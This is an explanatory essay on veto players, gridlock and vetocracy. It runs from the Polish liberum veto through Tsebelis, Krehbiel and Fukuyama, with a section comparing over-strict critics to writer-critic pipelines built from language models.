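# Gridlock and Vetocracy: What It Costs to Let Opponents Block a Decision

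## What a veto is and what can go wrong with one

The liberum veto (Latin for "I freely obstruct") was a rule of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, that let a single deputy end a session and void everything it had agreed. The king assented to all of a session's bills together at its close, so a session that broke up early produced no laws. Deputies carried instructions from regional assemblies of nobles, and one deputy's objection counted as the objection of a whole district. Until the middle of the seventeenth century, according to the historian Mindaugas Šapoka in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, individual objections could make the majority reconsider and take account of the provinces. In 1652 a deputy for the first time refused to let a Sejm run past its term, and in 1669 an objection for the first time broke one up. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733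 to 1763, only one Sejm avoided being broken up. Foreign courts could end a session by bribing just one deputy. *Economic Consequences of State Failure* (Malinowski, 2019) repeats a count in which objectors ended 28 sessions between 1697 and 1763, with Russia behind 11 and Prussia and France behind seven each.

Much of the legislation that the Sejm failed to pass was routine. Malinowski compared the Sejm's acts from 1505 to 1772 with rye prices in six cities, and found that prices converged when the Sejm sat and regulated matters such as tolls, taxes and measures, and diverged when it did not. The Commonwealth's neighbours began partitioning it in 1772, and by 1795 it no longer existed. Scholars disagree about how far the veto caused this. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, credits the unanimity rule with religious freedom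 and domestic peace in a deeply divided country, at a time of violent religious conflict elsewhere in Europe. Roháč concedes that unanimity was a poor way to decide on defence, but doubts that the veto alone could have brought down the state. Šapoka also doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the country.

### Vetoes, overrides and escalation

A *veto* is the power to stop a decision by refusing to agree to it. Most governments give that power to fewer holders than the Sejm did. The political scientist George Tsebelis compares governments by counting their *veto players*, the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change. In Greece, a new law needs only a vote of parliament (Tsebelis 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*). In the United States, it needs the House, the Senate and the president. The *status quo* is whatever stays in force if the veto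 players do not agree.

An *override* is a decision to go ahead despite an objection, under a stated rule. Two thirds of each chamber of Congress can override an American president. The Sejm also had a kind of override. When it met as a "confederation", between kings or in an emergency, it decided by majority and a lone deputy could not stop it. Less creditably, it could also overrule a deputy because of his rank, with no stated rule and regardless of the merit of his objection. A deputy from Vilnius sat at the front of the hall, and the others paid attention when he objected. A deputy from Minsk sat at the back, and Šapoka describes how the Sejm could act as though it had not heard him.

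*Escalation* sends a disputed decision to another judge instead of letting either side win by default. Until the early 1990s, IBM let any department head "non-concur" with a company-wide strategy. The dispute then went to the department heads' superiors, who often spent several months on it. A drawback of escalation is that it takes up the time of whoever is at the top.

### Why a veto is never neutral

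A veto favors the side that prefers what happens when nobody agrees, because that side only has to refuse, while the other side needs everyone's consent. If no policy exists that every veto player prefers to the status quo (Tsebelis calls this an empty *winset*), nothing changes, however bad the status quo is. Tsebelis concludes that whether an observer prefers stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo. He calls this a tautology and says he is surprised by how often people ignore it. On this view, someone who admires the American constitution for its stability should not blame Congress and the president when little happens.

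A veto does not always leave things as they were. Poland had very few permanent taxes, and each successful Sejm voted a general tax afresh. When a session failed to produce one, the king had to approach the regional assemblies separately, and some refused to pay. Blocking the Sejm therefore put the state's income at risk. If taxes had continued until repealed, the same veto would have protected that income. Whom a veto favours depends on what happens after it is used, which is often determined by a separate rule, such as one on when taxes expire.

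### Two errors and two failures

A body that judges proposals can make two kinds of mistake: it can block a good proposal, which is a *false rejection*, or pass a bad one, which is a *false acceptance*. Some papers call a false rejection a false positive and others a false negative, depending on whether they think of the judge as looking for faults or for merit. The false-rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the judge blocks, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals that it passes. Either rate means little alone, since a judge who rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero.

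Both errors concern single decisions. A process can also fail as a whole, and it can do so in two ways:

- *Inaction*: hardly anything passes, good or bad. Political scientists speak of *gridlock* when the status quo survives although a majority, or the public interest on some stated measure, favours changing it. Francis Fukuyama's word *vetocracy* describes a government in which so many actors can block that collective action fails.
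- *Rubber-stamping*: approval no longer depends on the quality of what comes up for approval. Objections may still arrive, but the people in charge overrule them as a matter of routine.

An over-strict critic can cause both of these problems, even though one of them might seem to come from a critic who is too lax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee receives 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad. Its critic objects to all 20 bad ones and to 76 of the good ones. If an objection is final, the result is inaction, because only four proposals go ahead. The committee avoids every bad proposal but loses 95% of the good ones.

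If the committee's chair can overrule the critic, she has 96 objections to review, 76 of them groundless. An objection is barely evidence that a proposal is bad, because a proposal picked at random has a 20% chance of being bad, and one with an objection has a 20 in 96 chance, or about 21%. To find the 20 bad proposals, she would have to repeat the critic's work. She eventually approves all 96, so the committee adopts every bad proposal it received, even though the critic correctly objected to each one and still has a false-acceptance rate of zero.

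The chair's habit is reasonable if she cannot tell the objections apart. Passing all 96 contested proposals is better than blocking them all unless a bad proposal does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a good one does good (76 divided by 20). Her habit turns out badly when one of the 20 bad proposals is much worse than the rest. Changing her powers only moves the committee between blocking good proposals and passing bad ones. A quick and easy way to sort objections would help, and so would a more discriminating critic. If a critic objected to the same 20 bad proposals but only four good ones, the objections would be worth reading because 20 of the 24 would be right.

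### The same arrangement with AI models

AI developers now build this arrangement out of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. One model writes a draft, and a second, called the *critic*, accepts it or rejects it with reasons. If the critic rejects the draft, the first model revises it. A rule determines when the process stops.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, describes about the simplest version possible, which works on olympiad mathematics problems:

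1. A model writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and replies ACCEPT or REJECT with a written critique.
3. After an ACCEPT, the solution is final.
4. After a REJECT, the first model receives its own solution together with the critique and revises once. Whatever it returns is final.

Strictly speaking, this critic has no veto. It can force a second attempt, but it cannot stop an answer from going out, and the first model may return the same answer. Tanveer also counted an empty or unreadable review as an ACCEPT, so the draft stood. For one of the critics in the experiment, this rule settled 16 of the 100 problems.

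Other pipelines allow more rounds, which makes the stopping rule more important. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of such designs, recommends a quality threshold or a limit on rounds, because the models may otherwise over-edit or alternate between versions. A limit doesn't determine what happens to work that is still in dispute when the rounds run out, and developers have chosen quite different defaults for that case.

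According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, the usual choice is to run a fixed number of rounds and return the last draft. The writer's draft therefore goes through even if the critic still objects. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system that generates training tasks for computer-using agents and instead discards and logs a task after five failed rounds. Its developers saw no point in a higher limit because most tasks that still failed by then had ambiguous instructions or specifications that no revision could satisfy. The automated research system in *SciDER* (2026) sends the critic's verdict, PASS or REVISE, to a human expert or, in unattended runs, to another AI agent that checks the critic's claims. It also limits each agent to two retries by default, so that repeated rejections cannot stall the work.

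Shrivastava's experiment had a problem similar to the committee's. It compared several stopping rules on 60 questions that require a reader to combine facts from different passages. One rule ended the loop as soon as the critic approved a draft, but the loop ran for an average of 6.0 rounds, the maximum. So the critic either approved almost nothing before the limit or seldom opened its reply with "APPROVED", the word the program checked for. The sixth draft was then released regardless. The extra rounds did not visibly help. First drafts averaged 0.700 on the quality score and sixth drafts 0.670, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 60 questions. This is weak evidence about AI critics in general, because one small model served as writer, critic and judge, and the questions had short answers that often needed no revision. It does show that a pipeline can combine a critic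 that hardly ever approves a draft with a limit that releases one anyway.

*WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that writes test questions for business software, gives the common reason for using a second model, which is that a model may endorse its own output. The pipeline uses different prompts for drafting and criticising and, where possible, separate calls to a model. An ordinary program then applies fixed checks and gives the final verdict, so the critic only supplies reasons for revision.

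The idea of separating the roles comes partly from Eric Drexler's "open agency" proposal, which he made at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Under this proposal, some AI models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps under a budget, with people directing the whole process. Much earlier writing on AI safety had instead imagined a single powerful agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. Drexler adds that his proposal describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so a single very capable model could in principle fill every role. Separating the roles therefore does not guarantee independent judgement.

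Drexler also expects the proposing models to generate many plans, most of which nobody will use. This makes a false rejection less harmful, because if a critic throws out one good plan out of fifty, another good one probably remains. When there is only one draft, a critic that wrongly rejects it either blocks the work or sends a sound answer back for unnecessary changes.

### Four positions on the cost

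Four positions on what vetoes cost recur in the literature, and they are not all rivals:

- Adding veto players, or moving them further apart, makes the status quo harder to change, and whether that is a cost depends on the status quo.
- American government has accumulated so many points at which somebody can block a decision that it often cannot act even where action is plainly needed.
- Vetoes are worth the delay, because they stop or improve bad decisions and protect people whom a majority would otherwise ignore.
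- Blocking a decision often moves it elsewhere, to judges, officials or local powers who may face fewer checks.

The last of these has some support from Poland, where the regional assemblies took over lawmaking whenever a Sejm broke up. Tsebelis similarly expects judges or bureaucrats to step in where a legislature cannot act.

The positions differ on several questions of fact. Do more veto players lead to fewer important laws, or do politicians bargain around them? How many of the blocked proposals were good? Does a challenge improve the proposals that survive it, or only delay them? When a decision moves elsewhere, who makes it, and who can stop them? Experimenters can often count an AI critic's false rejections directly because the test problems come with reference answers, but highways and health-care bills have none, so the evidence about them has to be less direct.

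## The case that more vetoes mean less change

Political scientists long compared presidential systems with parliamentary ones, one chamber with two, and two parties with many. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing all governments by a single measure, their capacity to change policy. He argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their aims move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Cutting across the usual categories, *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) groups the United States with Italy, because both have several veto players, and Britain with Greece, because each has one.

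### Who counts as a veto player

Tsebelis calls veto players *institutional* if a constitution creates them, as with the American president and the two chambers of Congress, and *partisan* if they are political parties. A coalition government in Western Europe usually needs all its member parties to pass a bill, so each can block it even though no constitution gives it that power.

To count veto players, Tsebelis first lists the institutions whose consent a new law needs. If one fixed group of parties always supplies a chamber's majority, he then replaces the chamber with those parties. Finally, he drops any player whose consent adds no further restriction. For Germany, he starts with the governing parties in the lower house and adds another party if the upper house cannot reach a majority without it.

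The second step means that parties can gain vetoes without any change in the voting rule. In a parliament of five equal parties where any three can pass a law, no party has a veto, because the others can form a majority without it. If three of the parties form a lasting coalition, each of the three gains a veto, and fewer changes can pass than before.

### Three players on a line

Suppose three players must all agree on a tax level, and their ideal levels are 2, 5 and 9. Each votes for any proposal that is closer to their ideal than the status quo is.

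If the tax is now 0, the player at 2 accepts anything between 0 and 4. The other two also prefer everything in that range to 0, so the winset runs from 0 to 4. If the tax is now 3, the player at 2 wants it lower and the other two want it higher, so the winset is empty and the tax stays at 3.

If the player at 2 loses its veto and the tax is at 3, the player at 5 accepts anything between 3 and 7. The player at 9 also prefers all of those levels to 3, so any of them can replace the old one.

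With all three vetoes in place, no tax between 2 and 9 can change. That range is the *unanimity core*, the set of policies that the players cannot unanimously agree to replace. Without the player at 2, the core shrinks to the range from 5 to 9. Greater distance between the players makes change harder. If the player at 9 moved to 12 instead, the core would stretch from 2 to 12.

The player at 5 makes no difference as long as the players at 2 and 9 both have vetoes. A player supports a proposal if their ideal is on the proposal's side of the halfway point between the proposal and the status quo. If the players at 2 and 9 are both on that side, anyone between them is too. Tsebelis calls such a player *absorbed*, and he proves the same result for policies with any number of dimensions. Adding a hundred veto players between 2 and 9 would not make change any harder, so the number of veto players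 can be a poor measure of how hard change is.

The French president can refuse to sign an ordinance issued by the government, but cannot veto a law passed by parliament. The difference hardly matters when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, because his veto then adds no separate obstacle. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, had to work with a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

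Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of policies that could replace the status quo, but removing one does not guarantee change. A government with a single veto player may keep its current policies because that player likes them. Tsebelis therefore predicts that policy will be stable when there are many veto players with distant preferences, but does not predict that it will change when there are few.

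### When a veto player is a group

Most real veto players are groups that vote. On a single issue, a group that decides by simple majority acts like its middle member. With two or more issues, such as defence and social security, different majorities within the group want different things, so a proposer has more ways to form a majority.

Tsebelis expresses this with a result from the mathematics of voting. Let *d* be the distance from the group's centre to the status quo. Let *r* be the radius of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line for which the members on it, counted with those on either side, form a majority. Every policy that can beat the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. If *d* is 10, the limit is 10 for an individual, whose *r* is zero, and 12 for a group with an *r* of 1.

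Division inside a group can therefore make change easier, which is why cohesion appears on Tsebelis's list of obstacles. He uses this to explain health care policy under Bill Clinton. The House, the Senate and the president stood on different sides of existing policy, and three perfectly united players in those positions would have blocked every change. But the chambers were divided internally, so small changes remained possible, and some passed after Clinton's ambitious plan failed.

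The effect reverses when a group needs more than a simple majority. A high threshold requires the consent of members far from the centre, and the further out they are, the fewer proposals they and the other members will all accept. Policy is therefore especially hard to change in a polarised chamber with a supermajority rule.

Tsebelis cites the European Union as an example of lowering the number of votes needed for a decision. Until 1987, every national government could in practice block a decision in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, and the member states passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The new voting rule does not fully explain this, because the same governments had also just committed themselves to a single market.

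### The advantage of making the offer

The winset is the range of possible outcomes, and which of them occurs depends on who makes the proposals. A player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks the point they like best in the winset. The others accept because the alternative is the status quo. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out this logic in the 1970s for officials who put a budget to the voters. If the budget that would apply after a "no" vote is low enough, voters will approve more spending than they want.

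In the tax example, suppose the status quo is 0 and all three players have vetoes. The player at 2 would propose 2. The player at 9 would propose 4, the highest level the player at 2 will accept (assuming an indifferent player says yes). The table gives the results for other cases.

| Players with a veto | Status quo | Winset | Outcome if the lowest player proposes | Outcome if the highest player proposes |
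|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 9 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 3 | empty | 3 | 3 |
| 5 and 9 | 3 | 3 to 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 and 9 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 5 | 9 |

The gap between the last two columns measures the value of the right to propose, which is 4 in the widest winset and 0 in the empty one. Tsebelis concludes that the more stable policy is, the less it matters who controls the agenda. The first two rows also illustrate Romer and Rosenthal's point about the fallback. The player at 9 does better when the status quo is 0 than when it is 1, because the player at 2 is worse off at 0 and will concede more to change it.

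On this view, presidents have less power over legislation than their title suggests. Congress usually writes the bill, and the president can only accept or reject it. In a parliamentary system, the government writes most of the bills and parliament accepts or rejects them. Tsebelis traces the idea to Livy's history of Rome, which includes a complaint that the common people would never have an equal share in government while their tribunes had only a veto.

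### Pivotal votes in Congress

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the voting rules of the United States Congress. Under the Senate's *cloture* rule, ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. 41 senators can therefore stop a bill that the other 59 support by prolonging debate to prevent a vote, which is called a *filibuster*. Overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators are enough to prevent it.

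In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that completes the 60 needed to end a filibuster, or the two thirds needed to override a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. The members who cast those votes are the *pivots*. In his model, the median member proposes a bill, the filibuster pivot decides whether it comes to a vote, the president signs or vetoes it, and the veto pivot decides whether a veto stands.

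In a simplified example without the House, 100 senators stand in a row from left to right, with senator 1 at position 1, senator 2 at position 2, and so on. The president is at position 20.

- If policy is to the right of 20, the president will veto any move further right. Such a move needs the votes of senators 34 to 100 to override him, so senator 34 is the veto pivot.
- A move to the left needs the votes of senators 1 to 60 to end debate, so senator 60 is the filibuster pivot.

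If policy lies between the positions of senators 34 and 60, nothing can pass, because senator 34 opposes a move to the right and senator 60 opposes a move to the left. Krehbiel calls this range the *gridlock interval*.

One-party control does not remove gridlock. Suppose the president's party holds the House and the 55 Senate seats furthest to the left. Policy is at 58, and the party wants to move it to 50. Senator 60, from the other party, prefers 58 to 50. Together with the 40 senators further to the right, that makes 41 votes, enough to sustain a filibuster. Even if the president agreed exactly with the median senator, the filibuster alone would protect every policy between 41 and 60. Krehbiel concludes that divided government has little effect on how much Congress passes and that gridlock is normal whether government is divided or unified.

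Tsebelis takes the same view of the Senate. He says the filibuster builds divided government into American institutions, because the minority party almost always has enough seats to use it. Without the filibuster, his theory would have trouble explaining the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that important laws pass about as often under divided government as under unified government.

In the model, how far policy can move also depends on where it starts. If policy is at 30 in the example, the median senator can move it only to 38, because senator 34 would prefer the status quo to anything beyond that. If policy is at 10, senator 34 prefers 50 to the status quo, so the median senator can move it all the way to 50, with the support of 70 senators. Moderate policies are therefore hard to shift, while an extreme one can change a great deal at once, usually with votes from both parties.

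An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model (2020) uses family leave as its example of gridlock. Congress passed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, but George H. W. Bush vetoed both, and supporters could not reach two thirds in both chambers to override him. Bill Clinton signed a similar bill in 1993. This is like a policy at 63 in the numbers above. Moving it left takes 67 votes under a president on the right, and senator 67 refuses, but it takes only 60 under a president on the left, and senator 60 agrees. An election can therefore free some policies from gridlock and trap others at the opposite end of the interval.

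Krehbiel's model leaves out party leaders, who can keep a bill from reaching a vote. The pivots and existing policy are also hard to place on a common scale, and the voting record in Congress does not clearly support the model. The 60-vote rule lets 41 senators block a bill, but it is much less certain that pivots alone determine what passes.

### Tests across countries

Tsebelis ran the best-known test of his own theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He found that governments whose parties were further apart produced fewer of these laws and decrees. Governments that lasted longer produced more, as did those that differed sharply from their predecessors.

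The difference was fairly small. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, a review of this literature, Ganghof (2003) calculates that the most ideologically diverse government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is also no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which lasted a very long time.

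*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) is a later and much larger test. It counted important reforms in social, labour, economic and tax policy for each country and year, covering about 5,600 measures in 13 countries from the mid-1980s onwards. It found that a greater distance between the most extreme parties in government significantly reduced reform in *minimal winning* cabinets, meaning coalitions that would lose their majority if any member left. A few unusual governments are less likely to account for a result based on this many reforms.

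Neither test is an experiment, because countries do not get their veto players at random. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) show that parties are more likely to form a coalition if it would control a restrictive veto institution, such as a strong upper house, and that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish such an institution if its majority often differs from the government's. Politicians tend to avoid or remove the vetoes that would obstruct them most. The vetoes that remain may be milder than average, in which case the tests would understate how much a new veto could limit change.

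### Which players really have a veto?

Ganghof considers it common sense that people with vetoes use them to further their own interests. He thinks the hard part is identifying who has a veto and what they want. A researcher who can choose the veto players after seeing the result can nearly always find a set that fits. For example, Britain's single-party government made concessions on pension reform, which is hard to explain if that government is a single veto player. A study of the reform dealt with this by counting the British executive as several players.

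Coalition partners are the most disputed case. Some coalitions are *oversized*, meaning they contain more parties than they need for a majority. Tsebelis counts every member as a veto player anyway, because a government that ignores one of its parties risks breaking up. Other scholars point out that coalitions do outvote surplus members. Tsebelis concedes that a party is not a veto player if it dislikes a policy but does not want to bring down the government over it. He adds that distance between parties has a significantly stronger effect in coalitions without surplus members. Angelova and colleagues' result for minimal winning cabinets is consistent with that reply, though it also means that the theory works best in a limited class of governments.

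Tsebelis does not treat opposition parties as veto players when the government lacks a majority. He expects a minority government to sit near the political centre and to find some party that will accept its proposals for even a small gain. Ganghof replies that an opposition party may refuse a proposal it would gain from because voters would credit the government.

He expresses this as a *sacrifice ratio*, the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept divided by the distance between that ideal and the status quo. Suppose the status quo is at 3, an opposition party at 5 and the government at 9. In the standard model the ratio is 1, and the party accepts anything up to 7. With a ratio of 0.6 it accepts only policies within 1.2 of its ideal, so the most the government can get is 6.2. A junior coalition partner that enjoys being in office may have a ratio above 1. With a ratio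 of 1.5, a partner at 5 would accept 8, which is further from its ideal than the status quo is, so its formal veto restrains the government very little.

Bargains across issues can also allow change where the model predicts deadlock. The player at 2 might let the tax rise from 3 to 5 in return for a concession on defence. Tsebelis excludes such trades, arguing that almost any outcome becomes possible once they are allowed. Including them would make prediction much harder, but politicians do trade votes, so an empty winset on one issue is weaker evidence of deadlock than it appears in the example. How much weaker depends on whether the players trust each other to keep their side of the bargain later.

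### Measuring what the players want

Even if researchers agree on who the veto players are, they still have to work out what each one prefers. Ganghof distinguishes a party's preferences about outcomes, such as economic growth, from its preferences about policies, such as a particular tax rate. A party's policy preferences depend partly on its beliefs about what a policy will achieve, and those beliefs can change.

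Ganghof's example is the American tax reform of 1986, which put pressure on other rich countries to cut their rates. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with one veto player made larger cuts than countries with several, as the theory predicts. But some of the large cuts came from left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand, which did not in principle favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof infers that these governments had changed their minds about the effects of high rates. If so, coalition partners and upper houses could have changed their minds too, and the number of vetoes would have mattered much less. He reports evidence that they did, and notes that the Australian cuts passed a Senate that had the power to reject them.

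The labour-law test has the same weakness, because it measures ideological distance mainly with experts' scores of parties on a general left-right scale, and these scores do not change over time. Ganghof suspects that if the expected pattern had failed to appear, researchers would have blamed the scores and kept the theory. He therefore doubts that the test could count for or against veto player theory, which he would rather call a coherent framework than a testable theory.

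Tsebelis responds to this kind of doubt by applying his theory widely. He derives predictions about labour laws, budgets, the survival of cabinets and the independence of judges from the same few assumptions, and says that a failure in one area should lower confidence in the rest. That standard is fair, and it makes success harder to attribute to a lucky choice of data. But most of these tests need their own estimate of what the players want, so the measurement problem remains. *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change* (Tsebelis, König and Debus 2010) took stock of the research and still based its analysis on the players' power, their preferences and the location of the status quo.

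### Stable policy can be good or bad

Tsebelis argues that whether stability is desirable depends on the status quo, a question separate from these objections. The ability to change quickly is valuable where a small minority controls the government, as in South Africa under apartheid, but it threatens civil rights once a country has established them. Investors may also value a government that cannot easily change the rules. Tsebelis cites work by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment in countries where the political system made such changes difficult.

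Budget deficits are a useful test of Tsebelis's theory because many economists predict something different. They expect governments with more parties to run larger deficits, since each party demands money for its own supporters. Tsebelis expects these governments to continue whatever they were doing before. He cites Robert Franzese, who found that rich countries with many veto players tended to stick to their existing deficit patterns. Italy had high debt and kept running high deficits, while Switzerland had low debt and kept its deficits low. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems, which tend to have more veto players, were associated with low inflation in developed countries and high inflation in developing ones.

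The Swiss and the Italians could thus both have good reasons for reaching opposite judgements about the same kind of arrangement. A country can also vary the number of vetoes by subject, as the United States does by leaving monetary policy to its central bank. For everything else, Tsebelis thinks Americans will have to put up with a constitution designed for stability as long as the occasions when they need change and cannot get it are "not very frequent". His theory gives no estimate of how frequent they are.

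## The case that American government has become rule by veto

Tsebelis leaves open how often the United States needs to change a policy and cannot. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks this happens very often. He argued this in a 2013 essay for The American Interest and expanded the argument in *America in Decay* (2014).

His explanation starts with the Constitution, which gives several bodies authority over the same matters. Federal, state and local governments all have a say over toxic waste, for example, so each can obstruct the others. Since the 1980s the two main parties have also been far apart and evenly matched, which makes it harder for them to agree and leaves neither in control for long.

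Interest groups benefit when many people can block a decision. In Britain, the government writes the budget and the House of Commons votes on it once, usually within a week or two. Lobbying a single member achieves little, because members vote with their party. In the United States, congressional committees work on the budget for months and party leaders make deals with individual members to win their votes, so lobbyists have many chances to protect items they favour.

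The courts are the last part of the explanation. Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s, but it gave the new agencies less power than their European or Japanese counterparts and let more people sue instead. Private suits to enforce the law rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to over 22,000 by the late 1990s. Many were against private employers, so the figure does not measure how often lawsuits stopped the government from acting.

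Fukuyama uses a case from the legal scholar Robert Kagan to show how the parts combine. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland planned to deepen its harbour for larger container ships. It needed the approval of at least four federal agencies and their Californian counterparts, each of which could hold up the dredging without having the power to order it to start. Opponents went to court over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud, and the Environmental Protection Agency reacted to the lawsuits by doing as little as possible. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original cost.

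### What he adds to the theory of veto players

Unlike Tsebelis, Fukuyama also counts those who can obstruct a decision after a law has passed. A group that sues over a dredging plan is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because the port does not need its consent. But if the suit takes years, the port may abandon the plan or pay the group to drop the suit.

Fukuyama also thinks that the power to block laws worsens the ones that pass. Supporters of the 2010 health-care law had to make concessions to doctors, insurers and drug companies. He thinks the best response to the 2008 financial crisis would have been a short law that limited the size of banks or made them hold much more capital. Congress instead passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which runs to hundreds of pages. He admits that nobody will ever prove that the banks' campaign contributions changed particular votes. If the power to block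 does worsen laws, counting the laws Congress passes would miss much of what he means by vetocracy.

He defines *political decay* as institutions failing to adapt when circumstances change, either because people cling to old ideas or because insiders protect their position. In his account, American checks and balances used to make a dominant party pay attention to minorities, but they produce gridlock now that the parties are evenly matched.

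Finally, Fukuyama thinks the result is bad, whereas Tsebelis says whether it is bad depends on the status quo. Fukuyama's judgement rests on what he thinks the government should have done. Someone who thinks limiting the size of banks would have been a mistake can say the checks worked.

### The Forest Service

Fukuyama's main example is the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Its first head, Gifford Pinchot, hired university-trained foresters, although political parties had long handed out government jobs as rewards. He also won the agency freedom from routine interference by Congress. The agency's one goal was to use the forests' resources sustainably.

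In 1910 a fire in Idaho burned about three million acres and killed at least 85 people. After the public outcry, the U.S. Forest Service took on more and more firefighting. Early foresters did not understand that many western forests need regular fires, which make room for trees such as the ponderosa pine. Without regular fires, dense growth and dry brush built up, and the fires that broke out were larger. Fires in 1988 burned nearly 800,000 acres of Yellowstone National Park, and in the mid-1990s the agency officially adopted a policy of letting fires burn.

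By then, many more people lived in places prone to wildfire, and they lobbied the government to keep protecting their homes. The government could easily spend $1 million to save a $100,000 house. Environmentalists wanted the agency to preserve forests for their own sake. Congress kept adding duties, and the agency never dropped the old ones. Each duty had supporters outside the agency and a faction inside it.

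Conflicting duties make it easy to challenge an agency's decisions. If the law tells an agency both to sell timber and to protect wildlife, opponents of a timber sale can sue to protect the wildlife. In the early 1990s, lawsuits over the spotted owl, which the Endangered Species Act protected, effectively stopped logging on Forest Service and Bureau of Land Management land in the Pacific Northwest. The annual timber harvest across all national forests fell from roughly 11 billion board feet to three billion during the 1990s.

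This history shows how an agency can lose the freedom to set its own priorities, but it is weaker evidence that vetoes caused the damage. The agency adopted its most harmful policy, suppressing fires, while it was still fairly independent. A critic with the power to object might have helped. Fukuyama attributes the fall in logging partly to the timber market and changing public values, and says the agency had been selling timber for much less than it cost to produce. A conservationist could reasonably count the owl litigation as a success.

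The early agency may also have been more political than he suggests. Oregon State University's *Professionalism versus Politics*, a textbook chapter, traces the tension between foresters and politicians to Pinchot and President Theodore Roosevelt, and notes that fire helped win political support for the national forests.

### Why vetoes accumulate

Most vetoes began as a remedy for some abuse. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy* recounts the journalist Ezra Klein's view that Americans demanded a say over building projects because planners such as New York's Robert Moses had bulldozed whatever was in their way without consulting anyone. Fukuyama's *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* describes a similar origin for federal purchasing rules. Officials wrote some of them after corruption scandals and others to help small or minority-owned firms. The rules now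 fill hundreds of pages, and losing bidders can appeal.

Once a group has a veto, it has a reason to keep it even if everyone would be better off without any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each have a veto. Each veto gives its holder a benefit of 3, but the delays it causes do 1 unit of harm to every group, including the holder. Each group gains 3 from its own veto and loses 10 from all ten vetoes, for a net loss of 7. Yet a group that gave up its veto while the others kept theirs would lose the benefit of 3 and avoid only 1 unit of harm, leaving it 2 worse off.

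If all ten groups gave up their vetoes, each would be at 0. A group that gave up its veto alone would fall to −9, and a group that kept its veto while the other nine gave theirs up would be at 2. So no group wants to go first, and each would rather keep its veto even if the others gave theirs up. A deal that takes effect only if all ten give up their vetoes would solve the problem, unless a group values its veto at more than the 10 it would save. If the deal needs that group's consent, it can refuse or demand compensation.

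Fukuyama's examples include the congressional committees that oversee the many separate financial regulators and do not want to lose jurisdiction to a single regulator. He adds that neither party wants to give up interest-group money, and that those who would gain from reform are numerous but poorly organised. He takes this last point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that democracies accumulate interest groups in peacetime until a war or revolution breaks them up.

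Distrust of government makes the problem worse. Because Americans distrust officials, Congress binds those officials with detailed rules. The rules slow them down, which makes Americans trust them even less. The usual reform is to give the public more access, which mostly helps groups that are already well organised.

Politicians also have little to gain from removing a veto. Astral Codex Ten points out that journalists can interview the victims of a bad project, but hardly anyone notices a good project that never began. *The Path to Abundance, Part IV*, a blog post on the politics of such reforms, adds that there is little strong evidence that Americans vote based on politicians' specific accomplishments.

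These pressures make vetoes hard but not impossible to remove, as the European Union's move to majority voting showed. Fukuyama expects that the United States would need a shock to remove them. In a 2014 talk at the Carnegie Council, he recalled that Congress created a merit-based civil service only after a man who wanted a government job murdered President James Garfield.

### Housing and infrastructure

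During the coronavirus pandemic, Klein used Fukuyama's word to explain why the United States builds so little. He argued that too many people can stop a project, including in state and local government and even in private companies. He developed the argument with Derek Thompson in their book *Abundance* (2025). According to Public Seminar (2025), the book's examples include an estimate by New York's Citizens Budget Commission that long zoning and environmental reviews add $50,000 to $70,000 to the cost of each new home.

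Klein also discusses California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008 on the promise of trains by 2020 for $33 billion. 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted* (2025) recounts that by 2025 no trains were running and the projected cost had tripled. Environmental reviews stretched over a decade, and there were also lawsuits and political compromises. The economist Jeffrey Frankel repeats the book's comparison with China, which built more than 23,000 miles of high-speed line in the same period. That comparison is of little help in deciding which vetoes to remove, because China also lacks the independent courts and elections that Klein and Fukuyama want to keep.

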